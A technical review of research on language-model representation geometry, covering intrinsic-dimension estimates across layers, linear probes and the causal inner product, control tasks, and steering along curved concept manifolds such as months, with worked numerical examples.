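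The paper's second argument, for language models, is simpler. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different sequences of 20 tokens. Because this number is finite, the possible hidden states at any layer are separate points, and a small enough ball around any of them contains only that point. Shrinking the ball further doesn't reduce the share of data inside it, so the pointwise dimension is 0 at every layer. Allowing sequences of any finite length gives infinitely many hidden states, but they can still be listed one by one, and the pointwise dimension is still 0.

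Schulte and Rügamer measured last-token hidden states for 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in a Llama, a Mistral and a Pythia model. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which raises the estimated dimension. For example, if a point's first two neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.1, the log ratio of the distances is 0.095, which corresponds to about 10 dimensions. If both distances grow by 2, to 3.0 and 3.1, the log ratio falls to 0.033, which corresponds to about 30.

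They attribute the growing distances to the growing length of the hidden states. That can't be the whole explanation, because tripling every vector would triple both distances and leave their ratio unchanged. The layers must also add variation that makes the distances more equal, which would happen if each layer added components that pointed in many different directions for different prompts.

They also computed the entropy of the covariance spectrum, which is the logarithm of the effective rank described earlier, and the result fits this account. The entropy rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much like the Gride estimates, and the two profiles were also similar in image models. Average cosine similarity changed little with depth, and the number of coordinates stayed at 4,096. Schulte and Rügamer therefore interpret the rise and fall as a change in how variance is spread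 over directions.

The evidence for this reading is a visual resemblance between curves. A stronger test would draw random vectors from a Gaussian with the same covariance matrix as each layer's embeddings and run Gride on them. If the random vectors gave the same profile, the covariance spectrum would be enough to explain it. Any difference would show what the estimates add beyond the spectrum.

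### Does the theorem cover the published estimates?

One gap between the theorem and the published layer profiles is that the theorem concerns the limit as distances shrink to 0, while the estimators use the distances between actual samples. For example, a layer could wind a straight line into the 1,000-turn helix. The theorem covers this map because the map is Lipschitz and L can be any size, and the pointwise dimension is 1 both before and after. But an estimate from 10,000 points would rise from 1 to about 2, and it would correctly describe the sample, which looks like the surface of a cylinder at that scale.

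The other gap is that attention violates a condition of the theorem. The theorem relates a set of vectors to its image under a map, so each output vector must be a function of its input vector alone. With attention, the next layer computes the last token's hidden state from the hidden states at all earlier positions as well. For example, two prompts that end in "the" start with identical last-token embeddings but usually have different last-token hidden states one layer later, so no function of the last-token embedding alone can produce both.

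A two-token prompt shows how the dimension of last-token states could rise. Suppose each token can vary continuously, with the first described by a number a and the second by a number b. The second token's state starts as (b, 0), which traces a line as the prompt varies. If attention copies a into the second coordinate, the state becomes (b, a), which fills a plane. The last-token dimension has risen from 1 to 2, although every step is Lipschitz.

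The theorem does apply to the hidden states at all positions taken together. For 20 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, that is a vector of 81,920 numbers. In the example, this full state has dimension 2 throughout. The last token's state is part of it, so its dimension can't exceed 2, but it can rise towards that limit as attention gathers information. Schulte and Rügamer note that a last-token state depends on earlier positions, but they still treat the rise in its dimension as contradicting the theorem. The same problem affects their vision transformer results, which use a single marker token, but not their results for convolutional image networks, where they measured whole layers.

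Taken literally, their counting argument holds despite both objections. Last-token states come from a countable set of prompts, so their pointwise dimension is 0 at every layer, and an estimate of 20 is not measuring it. But this also removes the contradiction between layers, because if the true value is always 0, a flat profile at 20 would be just as wrong as a rising one. The argument shows that pointwise dimension is the wrong quantity for describing text, but leaves open what we can learn about text from finite-scale estimates.

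### When a point's neighbours all end in the same word

Estimates of intrinsic dimension may describe two different things, depending on how many samples share a last word. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) shows how this can reverse a conclusion.

Researchers first used Gride to compare the intrinsic dimension of nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B. They used 10,000 samples of each, and gave the model the text up to the target word. Nouns had clearly higher estimates in nearly every layer, but the noun samples contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition samples only about 43. When the researchers used 25 words from each class, with 400 samples per word, prepositions had the higher estimates.

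The reversal makes sense because hidden states for the same word tend to cluster together. Suppose there are N samples divided equally among n words, which gives m = N/n samples per word. A sample then has at most m − 1 neighbours with the same word. In this paper, k stands for the farther of the two neighbours that Gride compares, so k = 128 means the 64th and the 128th. (Cheng and colleagues use k for the nearer one.) This gives three cases:

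- If k is less than m, both neighbours can be the same word. The estimate then measures how that word's hidden state varies with context, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime.
- If k is at least 2m, both neighbours must be other words. The estimate measures how different words are arranged, which they call the global regime.
- If k lies between m and 2m, the estimate mixes the two.

The original comparison used about 4 samples per noun and 233 per preposition, at k = 128, so it compared the arrangement of different nouns with the variation of individual prepositions across contexts. In the matched comparison, both classes had 400 samples per word and were in the local regime.

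Osman and colleagues then tested the rule at six scales, from k = 16 to k = 512, on 11 sets of 10,000 samples with between 1 and 10,000 different nouns. When they plotted the estimates against k/m, the curves for all six scales nearly coincided and rose from k/m = 1, as predicted, with no fitted parameters. The transition also appeared at the predicted point in seven other models, when they used MLE instead of Gride, and in a set that mixed several parts of speech.

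The assumption that samples of the same word cluster together held well in the early and middle layers, where nearly all of a sample's m − 1 nearest neighbours had the same word. In the final layers, that share fell to 0.2–0.4 for the most varied sets, which was still far above chance.

In the local regime, sets with fewer different nouns had higher estimates, possibly because more samples per noun reveal more of the ways context changes its embedding. But in the global regime, sets with more nouns had higher estimates, up to a point. At k = 512, going from 2,500 to 5,000 nouns made almost no difference.

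The middle-layer peak appeared in both regimes, so it doesn't depend on whether the estimate is based on one word or many. This is some of the best evidence that the peak is a real feature of the hidden states. But sets near the transition between regimes also had a second, sharper peak in the late layers, which Osman and colleagues consider an artefact. As the same-word clusters spread out, an estimate that began in the local regime shifts into the global one.

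The second peak that Cheng and colleagues found might have the same origin. Their samples ended in whatever word came twentieth, so some last words were common and others rare. If "the" ended 5% of 10,000 sequences, each of those 500 sequences could have its 32nd and 64th neighbours among the other 499. A sequence that ended in a rare word could not, because too few others would share its last word. Their estimates would then blend the two cases. But the mix of common and rare last words can't explain why shuffled text had no strong peak, because shuffling kept the word frequencies the same.

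Multiple-choice prompts are probably an extreme case. Many templates end every prompt with the same token. All the neighbours then share that token, and the estimate measures only contextual variation. Comparing it with an estimate from ordinary text would again compare two different quantities.

### Do the vectors lie on a manifold?

Many papers interpret low estimates using the manifold hypothesis, the idea that real data lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A manifold looks flat up close, and each connected piece has the same number of dimensions throughout.

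Robinson, Dey and Chiang challenged the manifold hypothesis for token embeddings in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025). According to Mabrok, they used statistical tests and found that models' token embeddings are not well described as a manifold or as a fibre bundle, a space that looks locally like the product of two simpler spaces. If the local structure varies from token to token, a single dimension estimate for the whole embedding table averages over regions with different structures.

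Mabrok accepts this result for token embeddings but proposes that hidden states from the first layer onwards lie on a smooth manifold. Three observations support this. From the first layer, TwoNN and MLE follow similar profiles, whereas MLE gives inflated values for the token embeddings. Small neighbourhoods of hidden states are close to flat, with about 0.001% of their variance outside the main local directions. The estimated directions of the manifold also don't rotate sharply between neighbouring points.

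The agreement between the estimators adds little evidence, since both assume that points are scattered randomly with even density within small regions, and both use the same kind of distance ratio. The flatness measurements are more relevant, but they come from about 1,800 vectors per layer. That is very few for examining a 20-dimensional surface closely, because halving the typical distance between neighbours in 20 dimensions requires about a million times as many points.

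The hypothesis also needs a stated scale to be testable. A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, so every embedding table lies on some one-dimensional manifold, though the curve may have to bend sharply between tokens. A useful version would specify how sharply the surface may bend and how far the points may lie from it. Researchers could then check whether the estimated dimension stays the same across a range of neighbour distances. Detectors that use intrinsic dimension as a warning signal can work without any of this, as long as their estimates differ reliably between the texts they must distinguish.

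## Finding a concept's direction when variance is uneven

A linear probe or steering vector uses a single direction in the hidden states to represent a concept such as harmful intent. Researchers have several methods for finding that direction, and when variance is uneven, these methods can produce very different directions from the same hidden states.

### What "linear representation" means

According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions in their vector spaces. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, split this idea into three claims. For the concept male/female, they are:

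- Subspace: "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and similar differences between word vectors all point the same way.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read from the hidden state whether the next word is likely to be male or female.
- Intervention: adding a vector to the hidden state makes female words more likely without changing other concepts, such as the language of the text.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) adds linear separability, which means that a linear classifier can learn from labelled examples to tell the classes apart. Most probing studies test for this separability. The measurement claim is narrower because Park and colleagues take the probe's weights from word pairs.

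Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong claim, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak claim, that they represent some features this way. The strong claim is false, since GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak claim is almost impossible to refute, because finding a feature without a direction doesn't contradict it.

Lee and colleagues want every claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. How the feature is defined can matter a great deal. In a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but they distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

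Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a probe's weight vector and the difference between two hidden states are different kinds of mathematical object. The weight vector is a rule for turning a hidden state into a score, whereas the difference is a displacement. A computer stores both as lists of d numbers, but they respond differently to a change of coordinates.

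Suppose a concept's displacement and its probe are both (1, 1), so the cosine between them is 1. The kind of rescaling described in the first section could multiply the first coordinate of every normalised final hidden state by 10 and divide that of every unembedding by 10. The model's behaviour would not change, but the displacement would become (10, 1), and the probe would have to become (0.1, 1) to give the same scores. The cosine between them would fall to 0.20.

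Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert probes into displacements consistently under every such change of coordinates. The conversion requires an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Computing cosine similarity also requires choosing one, so a high cosine between a probe and a steering vector is evidence that they match only if that choice is justified.

### Difference of means and the covariance correction

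The simplest way to find a direction is to take the difference δ between the mean hidden states of the positive and negative examples. A covariance-corrected probe uses Σ⁻¹δ instead, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states within each class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides the component of δ along each principal direction by the variance in that direction.

For example, suppose the class means differ by δ = (1, 1), and both classes have a variance of 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, with no correlation. How well a probe w separates them depends on the gap between the classes' average scores, measured in standard deviations of the scores within a class:

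separation = (w · δ) / √(wᵀΣw)

With w = δ, the gap is 2 and the standard deviation is √101 ≈ 10.05, so the separation (the gap divided by the standard deviation) is 0.20. The corrected probe, Σ⁻¹δ = (0.01, 1), has a gap of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 1.005, so its separation is 1.00. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.56 for δ, barely better than guessing, and 0.76 for the corrected probe.

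The class means differ by the same amount in both coordinates, but the first coordinate is ten times as noisy. Because δ weights the two equally, noise from the first obscures the signal from the second. No linear probe separates these classes better than Σ⁻¹δ. If both classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance matrix, logistic regression, a common way to train a probe, approaches this direction as the amount of data grows.

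Dividing by the variance helps when δ has components in both noisy and quiet directions. Even a modest difference between the classes in an outlier dimension is enough to cause this. If δ lies entirely along one principal direction, the division changes its length but not its direction, so the two probes rank every example identically.

The corrected probe's scores also stay the same under any linear change of coordinates. For example, dividing the first coordinate of the hidden states by 10 turns δ into (0.1, 1) and makes both variances 1. This raises the separation for δ from 0.20 to 1.00 but leaves the corrected probe's scores unchanged.

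The best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it. Adding δ to a hidden state moves it by exactly the difference between the two class means, but adding (0.01, 1) does not. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) cites a study of truthfulness in which probe weights worked significantly worse as steering vectors than differences between hidden states.

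### When too few samples cancel the gain

The separation of 1.00 assumes that the researcher knows Σ exactly. In practice, the researcher has to estimate Σ from a sample, and inverting the estimate gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest estimated variances. Many of those variances are small only by chance. For example, if all 4,096 true variances are 1, a sample of 5,000 normally distributed hidden states gives estimates from about 0.01 to 3.6 along the sample's principal directions. The inverse then weights some directions hundreds of times more than others, although all of them are equally noisy.

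Adding a third coordinate to the earlier example, with a true variance of 1 and no true difference between the classes, shows the damage. In this example, a small sample underestimates the coordinate's variance as 0.01 and shows a class difference of 0.1 by chance. The table gives the true performance of three probes built from that sample.

| Probe | Weights | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
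| Difference of means | (1, 1, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Full correction | (0.01, 1, 10) | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Correction after adding 1 to each variance | (0.01, 0.50, 0.10) | 0.98 | 0.76 |

The full correction is now worse than no correction, because it gives its largest weight to a coordinate that contains only noise.

For normally distributed data, if the researcher knows δ but estimates Σ from n samples in d dimensions, the squared separation falls on average to about (n − d + 2)/(n + 1) of its best value. With 4,096 dimensions and 4,200 samples, that fraction is 2.5%, so a separation of 1.00 would drop to about 0.16, below the 0.20 that the difference of means gives. Even 8,200 samples would preserve only half of the squared separation, and errors in δ would lower it further.

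The last row of the table uses regularisation, which replaces Σ⁻¹δ with

(Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

Adding λ to every variance before inverting prevents a variance that is tiny by chance from producing a huge weight. Setting λ to 0 gives the full correction, and the direction approaches δ as λ grows. Researchers can choose λ by testing several values on held-out examples.

Regularisation can hide a real signal in low-variance directions. If λ is 1, it treats directions with true variances of 0.01 and 0.0001 almost the same, although the second may carry a much clearer signal. Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has a similar bias. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) note in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* that this penalty favours high-variance directions, where a small weight is enough to change the scores a lot.

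Standardising each coordinate, as Timkey and van Schijndel did, is a cheaper alternative when a few outlier dimensions cause most of the unevenness.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues looked for an inner product that would connect the subspace, measurement and intervention claims. Their theory covers the final hidden state h, where the model's scores are dot products with the unembeddings. If γ is a token's unembedding, then

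log [P("queen") / P("king")] = h · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

The difference between the two unembeddings is therefore a probe for this pair of words. If "woman" minus "man" is parallel to this difference, the same direction is also a probe for that pair, which connects the subspace claim to the measurement claim.

Changing one concept without affecting another can require adding a vector other than the concept's unembedding difference. Suppose the unembedding difference for male to female is (1, 0) and the difference for lower case to upper case is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to h raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises the log odds of "King" over "king" by 1. Adding (1, −1) has the same effect on gender and none on capitalisation.

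Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same. Gender and capitalisation are separable, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once. A causal inner product is a rule

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv

that makes the unembedding directions of separable concepts perpendicular. In the example, M can be the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying by M turns the gender probe (1, 0) into the steering vector (1, −1). It also turns the capitalisation probe (1, 1) into (0, 1), which changes capitalisation and leaves gender alone. In general, M converts the direction that reads a concept into the direction that changes it.

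Finding M directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If a word drawn at random turns out to be French, for example, that reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption allows M to be the inverse covariance matrix of the unembeddings:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

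This choice isn't unique, because M has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries and making concepts perpendicular fixes only d(d − 1)/2 of them. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing the remaining d, so they use the simplest option.

The formula looks like the covariance-corrected probe, but it uses Cov(γ)⁻¹, computed from the unembeddings, to turn a probe into a displacement. The covariance-corrected probe starts with a displacement and turns it into a probe using Σ⁻¹, which is computed from hidden states. Both give consistent results when the coordinates change. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the inner product and describes it as a change of coordinates that leaves the model's output probabilities the same.

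### What the first experiments showed

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words matched the concept's average direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Under the causal inner product, most concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related ones, such as two verb forms, often were not.

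They also used the French-to-Spanish direction as a probe on Wikipedia passages. It separated the two languages, while the male-to-female direction did not. In a steering test, they added the male-to-female vector to the final hidden state after the words "Long live the". The most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five.

The steering results add less evidence than they seem to. At the final layer, adding α Cov(γ)⁻¹v to h changes the log odds between two tokens by α times the causal inner product of v and the difference between their unembeddings. Steering along the gender direction therefore leaves the odds of "King" over "king" unchanged exactly when gender and capitalisation are perpendicular under that inner product, which the comparison of directions had already measured. The Wikipedia test is more independent because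 it uses hidden states from ordinary text, but it tests only the probe, not the inner product.

The theory also covers only a narrow set of concepts. Nguyen and Leng point out that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and rank in a deck of cards. A concept such as truthfulness has no pair of single words, because a sentence like "The earth is flat" is false as a whole, not because of any one token. Lee and colleagues add that the proofs apply only to the last layer, whereas studies of sentiment, political perspective and truthfulness often find that probes and steering vectors work best in the middle layers.

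### Perpendicular by default

Finding that concepts are nearly perpendicular is weak evidence for the theory, because arbitrary vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues make this objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which they posted on the forum LessWrong and presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference. They mainly criticize a follow-up by Park and colleagues, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which represents categories such as "animal" as vectors. Park and colleagues predict, for example, that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal".

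Golechha and colleagues ran the follow-up's code on groups of words that should not have this structure. Joy and sadness came out nearly perpendicular, although they had expected opposites to point in opposite directions. Nonsense categories, each made of around a hundred unrelated objects, also came out nearly perpendicular. The same geometry appeared when they replaced the model's unembeddings with random, untrained vectors.

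Two random vectors in n dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√n. For the Gemma model tested, which has 2,048 dimensions, that is 0.022, or about 1.3 degrees from a right angle. Whitening brings vectors even closer to right angles because it removes the shared directions that would otherwise make them alike.

An extreme case shows why made-up categories pass the test. Suppose whitening has made the vectors of six tokens, a to f, perpendicular with length 1. Put a, b and c in an arbitrary group and represent the group by the average of their vectors. The dot product of this average with a is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. The group's vector is therefore perpendicular to the difference between a and the group, exactly as the theory predicts for real categories. (The post uses sums instead of averages, which gives −2 instead of 0 here, but averaging repairs the example.)

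Steering both ways is possible even if opposite concepts are perpendicular, contrary to the post's claim. If the vectors for joy and sadness are perpendicular and have length 1, joy minus sadness has a dot product of 1 with joy and −1 with sadness. Adding this difference to a hidden state moves the state towards joy, and subtracting it moves the state towards sadness.

Related concepts in Llama 2 were not perpendicular. Random directions alone would not explain this, but shared words might. If French, German and Spanish words all had perpendicular vectors of equal length, the French-to-German and French-to-Spanish differences for the same French word would still have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract that word's vector. A fairer test would compare real concepts with made-up ones that share words in the same way.

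### The test across 17 models

Acharya and colleagues tested whether the causal inner product helps predict a concept's direction in one language from its direction in another. They whitened each language's space using the covariance of its unembeddings, found the rotation that best aligned the two spaces, and used that rotation to map the concept's vector from the first language to the second. Then they measured the cosine between the predicted vector and the one they found directly in the second language.

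The control kept the real variances but assigned them to random perpendicular directions. If the inner product captures something about meaning, the real directions should do better than the random ones.

Real whitening and the control performed about equally well. Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat alignment without whitening in 50.3% of cases, and the control did so in 51.0% (p = 0.95 for the difference). Both increased cosine by about 0.001 on average. Acharya and colleagues attribute any benefit to the damping of high-variance directions, but win rates this close to half indicate hardly any benefit.

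The researchers report adding 0.1 to every variance before whitening, and this much regularisation may have weakened the test. Llama-3.2-1B's input embeddings have a length of about 1 across 2,048 dimensions, so their average variance is about 0.0005. If its unembeddings are on the same scale and the researchers didn't rescale them first, adding 0.1 would remove most of the difference between the real and random versions. The result is good reason not to expect the inner product to help with this task, but it doesn't refute the theorem behind it.

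### Concepts in quiet directions

While preparing that test, Acharya and colleagues noticed that concept directions lie mostly outside the directions in which a model's unembeddings vary most. They computed difference-of-means vectors for 27 concepts from final-layer hidden states. For each vector, they then took the unembeddings' principal directions, from highest variance to lowest, until these accounted for half of the vector's squared length, and recorded how much of the unembeddings' variance these directions covered.

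The average was 76% of the variance for random vectors and 93% for concept vectors, which means that concepts lie mostly in low-variance directions. The gap was clear in 14 of the 17 models. It was about zero in the two Llama 3.2 models, and in OLMoE the concepts lay in higher-variance directions than random vectors did.

Subtraction could produce this pattern by itself, since it cancels whatever two paired words share. To check, the researchers also examined sparse autoencoder features and logistic regression probes, using a score that is negative when a vector avoids high-variance directions. Both had negative scores, but so do random vectors, because they spread evenly over all directions while the variance is concentrated in a few. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes averaged −0.185 and random vectors −0.175, so the probes add almost no evidence for the pattern in that model. The difference-of-means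 vectors, at −0.272, are further below the random vectors.

Acharya and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the unembeddings of all four models they checked. Differences between concept words lay more in high-variance directions than differences between random tokens did. The researchers suggest that the models rotate concepts from one arrangement to the other as they process text.

Park and colleagues' formula offers another explanation. Suppose unembeddings have variances of 100 and 1 along two uncorrelated coordinates, and a concept's unembedding direction is (10, 1). Multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a hidden-state direction of (0.1, 1), which reduces the high-variance coordinate's share of squared length from 99% to 1%. Displacements between hidden states would then lie in low-variance directions because the matching unembedding differences lie in high-variance ones. Acharya and colleagues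 didn't test this explanation, but it means their positive finding may partly support the inner product that their first test failed to support.

The finding is about the variance of unembeddings, but Σ⁻¹δ depends on the variance of hidden states. The finding therefore doesn't establish that concepts avoid the hidden states' noisy directions. It also comes from simple contrasts between words, and the researchers leave open whether concepts such as honesty behave the same way.

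### Control tasks

Probe accuracy also needs a baseline, because a probe can learn a task without revealing much about how the model represents it. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a bias can fit any labelling of 4,097 training examples, unless the examples all lie on one hyperplane. Testing on new examples exposes this memorisation, but not if the same words appear in both the training and test data.

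Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can learn in this way. A control task gives each word a random label, such as a made-up part of speech, and the word keeps that label throughout the dataset. The labels are unrelated to grammar or meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

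Suppose one probe gets 97% accuracy on parts of speech and 92% on the control task, while a simpler probe gets 95% and 71%. The first is more accurate on parts of speech, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 24 for the second. The simpler probe therefore gives better evidence that the hidden states encode parts of speech. For a safety probe trained on prompts built from templates, a researcher could create a similar control task by giving each template a random label.

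When a linear probe has low accuracy, the information may still be present in another form. Lee and colleagues describe work by White and colleagues in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones.

### From reading a concept to showing that the model uses it

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, but every later weight that multiplies it is 0. A probe on that coordinate would have an AUROC of 1, but deleting the coordinate wouldn't change the model's behavior.

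A probe can also detect something that is only correlated with the concept. Park and colleagues give the example of French text that is disproportionately about men. A probe for French trained on such text could rely partly on gender.

Lee and colleagues separate the claim that a representation forms from the claim that the model uses it, which studies often merge. A probe can test whether the representation forms, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. The researcher changes the hidden state and checks whether the output changes as expected for that concept. The researcher then compares this effect with that of same-sized changes in random directions, and checks that unrelated concepts, which should not change, stay the same.

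One such intervention copies part of the hidden state from one prompt to another. If u is a direction of length 1, the new hidden state is

h_new = h + [(h_source − h) · u] u

This replaces the first prompt's value along u with the second prompt's and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. The copied value is within the range that real prompts produce, whereas a large steering vector may push the value outside that range.

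Uneven variance can make this test misleading. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, suppose the two prompts sit at their class means, so their hidden states differ by (1, 1). Copying along δ moves the first prompt's hidden state by (1, 1), but copying along the corrected probe, (0.01, 1), moves it by only about (0.01, 1.01). If later layers use the first coordinate to detect the concept, copying along the corrected probe would have almost no effect, and a researcher who used this more accurate probe would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

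## Curved representations and the reliability of steering

A steering vector moves every hidden state in the same direction, which suits a concept that lies along a straight line. But some concepts lie on curves. Language models represent the months of the year in a circle and historical years along a curved line. Curvature is one possible reason why steering fails on some inputs. Another is that the examples used to compute the vector imply different directions, or overlap too much to define a clear one.

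### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to how often words appear near each other. They score each pair of words i and j by

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)] ≈ ln[P_ij / (P_i P_j)]

Here P_ij is the probability that the two words occur close together, and P_i P_j is the probability if they occurred independently. A score of 0 means the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and a positive score means they do so more often. Embedding models such as Word2Vec approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of these scores, so the scores are enough to calculate the geometry of the embeddings.

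For months, the score depends mainly on the interval between them. January and March score about the same as June and August. The four seasons make a small example, with invented scores that depend only on how many seasons apart two words are:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

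Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Mathematicians call this a circulant matrix, and its eigenvectors are always waves, whatever the numbers in the first row. Here they are:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 4. This is constant, so centring removes it.
- (1, 0, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 2. This is a cosine wave that completes one cycle a year.
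- (0, 1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 2. This is the matching sine wave.
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0. This wave completes two cycles a year and drops out.

We get the embeddings by scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue. After centring, spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the scores contain only the intervals between seasons.

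With twelve months, the faster waves don't drop out completely. In Wikipedia text, Karkada and colleagues found that the scores fall roughly exponentially with the interval, and they derived the size of the wave that completes n cycles a year:

a_n ∝ 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²)

Here σ is the time, in half-years, over which the association falls by a factor of e. If σ is 1, the twice-a-year wave is about half the size of the once-a-year wave. The two largest principal components therefore show a circle, and the third bends it into a saddle.

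Years don't wrap around as months do, so their waves don't complete a whole number of cycles and the curve stays open. The measured curve also has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that the scores there no longer depend only on the interval between years.

The predicted shapes matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. "May" was an exception in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it moved back towards the circle when the prompt began "The month of the year is". The proofs cover only word embeddings, so the evidence for the same cause in language models is that the shapes are similar.

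### Erasing the links between months

The circle does not depend only on how often months appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues erased that information by setting P_ij to P_i P_j for every pair of months, which made every pair's score 0. When they recalculated the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the correct order.

The paper's abstract describes this as removing all the sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment changed only the matrix. Deleting the sentences would be a harsher test because it would also weaken the links between months and the other words in those sentences.

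The circle remained because those other words also vary with the seasons. "Ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. If N words vary with the seasons, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, but pairs of months fill only 144 entries of the matrix. When N is large, changing those entries barely affects the leading eigenvectors.

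The circle also depends on the limited number of dimensions. In the simplest version of the theory, embeddings with as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words would reproduce every score, including the zeros, and the circle would disappear. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the embeddings mainly keep the patterns that many words share.

### What a straight vector does on a curve

A linear probe can still read a position on a curve. Karkada and colleagues used a linear probe to decode the year from word embeddings, and its error on the training years fell as they gave it more principal components. Steering is harder because later layers must be able to process the new hidden state it produces normally.

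In the seasons example, the steering vector from spring to autumn is (−2, 0). At half strength it moves spring to (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which is equally far from all four seasons. If two points on a circle of radius 1 are an angle θ apart, their midpoint is cos(θ/2) from the centre. For months one step apart, that distance is 0.97, so the straight line between them stays close to the circle. For months three steps apart it is 0.71, and for months six steps apart it is 0.

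Repeating a short step doesn't help. Adding the January-to-February vector to January six times gives a point roughly in the direction of April and three times as far from the centre as any month, instead of July.

A hidden state inside the circle might still make sense, for example when the model is unsure which month is correct. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested what happens there. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 hidden states for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the model's hidden state with each of 50 points along either the curve or a straight line.

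Along the curve, probability moved through the days in order. Along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day. To put a number on this, the researchers fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities and added up how far the steered outputs strayed from it:

| Concept | Straight line | Along the curve |
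|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the curve, because the curve passes through the average hidden state for every answer along the way, while the straight line uses only the two ends. A second experiment partly avoids this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a sequence of natural outputs and searched for hidden states that would produce them. For months, the hidden states they found followed the fitted curve better than a straight line (an R² of 0.75 compared with 0.32). For ages, the curve fitted less well but still better than the line (0.47 compared with 0.24).

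In the experiment, a straight line gives unnatural results on the way to a target, but both routes end at the same hidden state, so the experiment doesn't show that straight steering fails to reach the target. Curvature should matter most when an engineer wants an intermediate setting or steers past the last example.

### Steering a model's estimate of an average

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the intermediate setting has an exact correct answer. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that curve. As the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the hidden states traced a smooth, bent line.

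They then tried to move the model's estimate from 300 to 500. The straight method added half the difference between the average last-layer hidden states for 300 and 700. The mean of the predictions reached 500, but their spread became much wider than 100. When they instead moved the hidden states along a curve fitted through the average hidden states for the intermediate means, the spread stayed close to 100.

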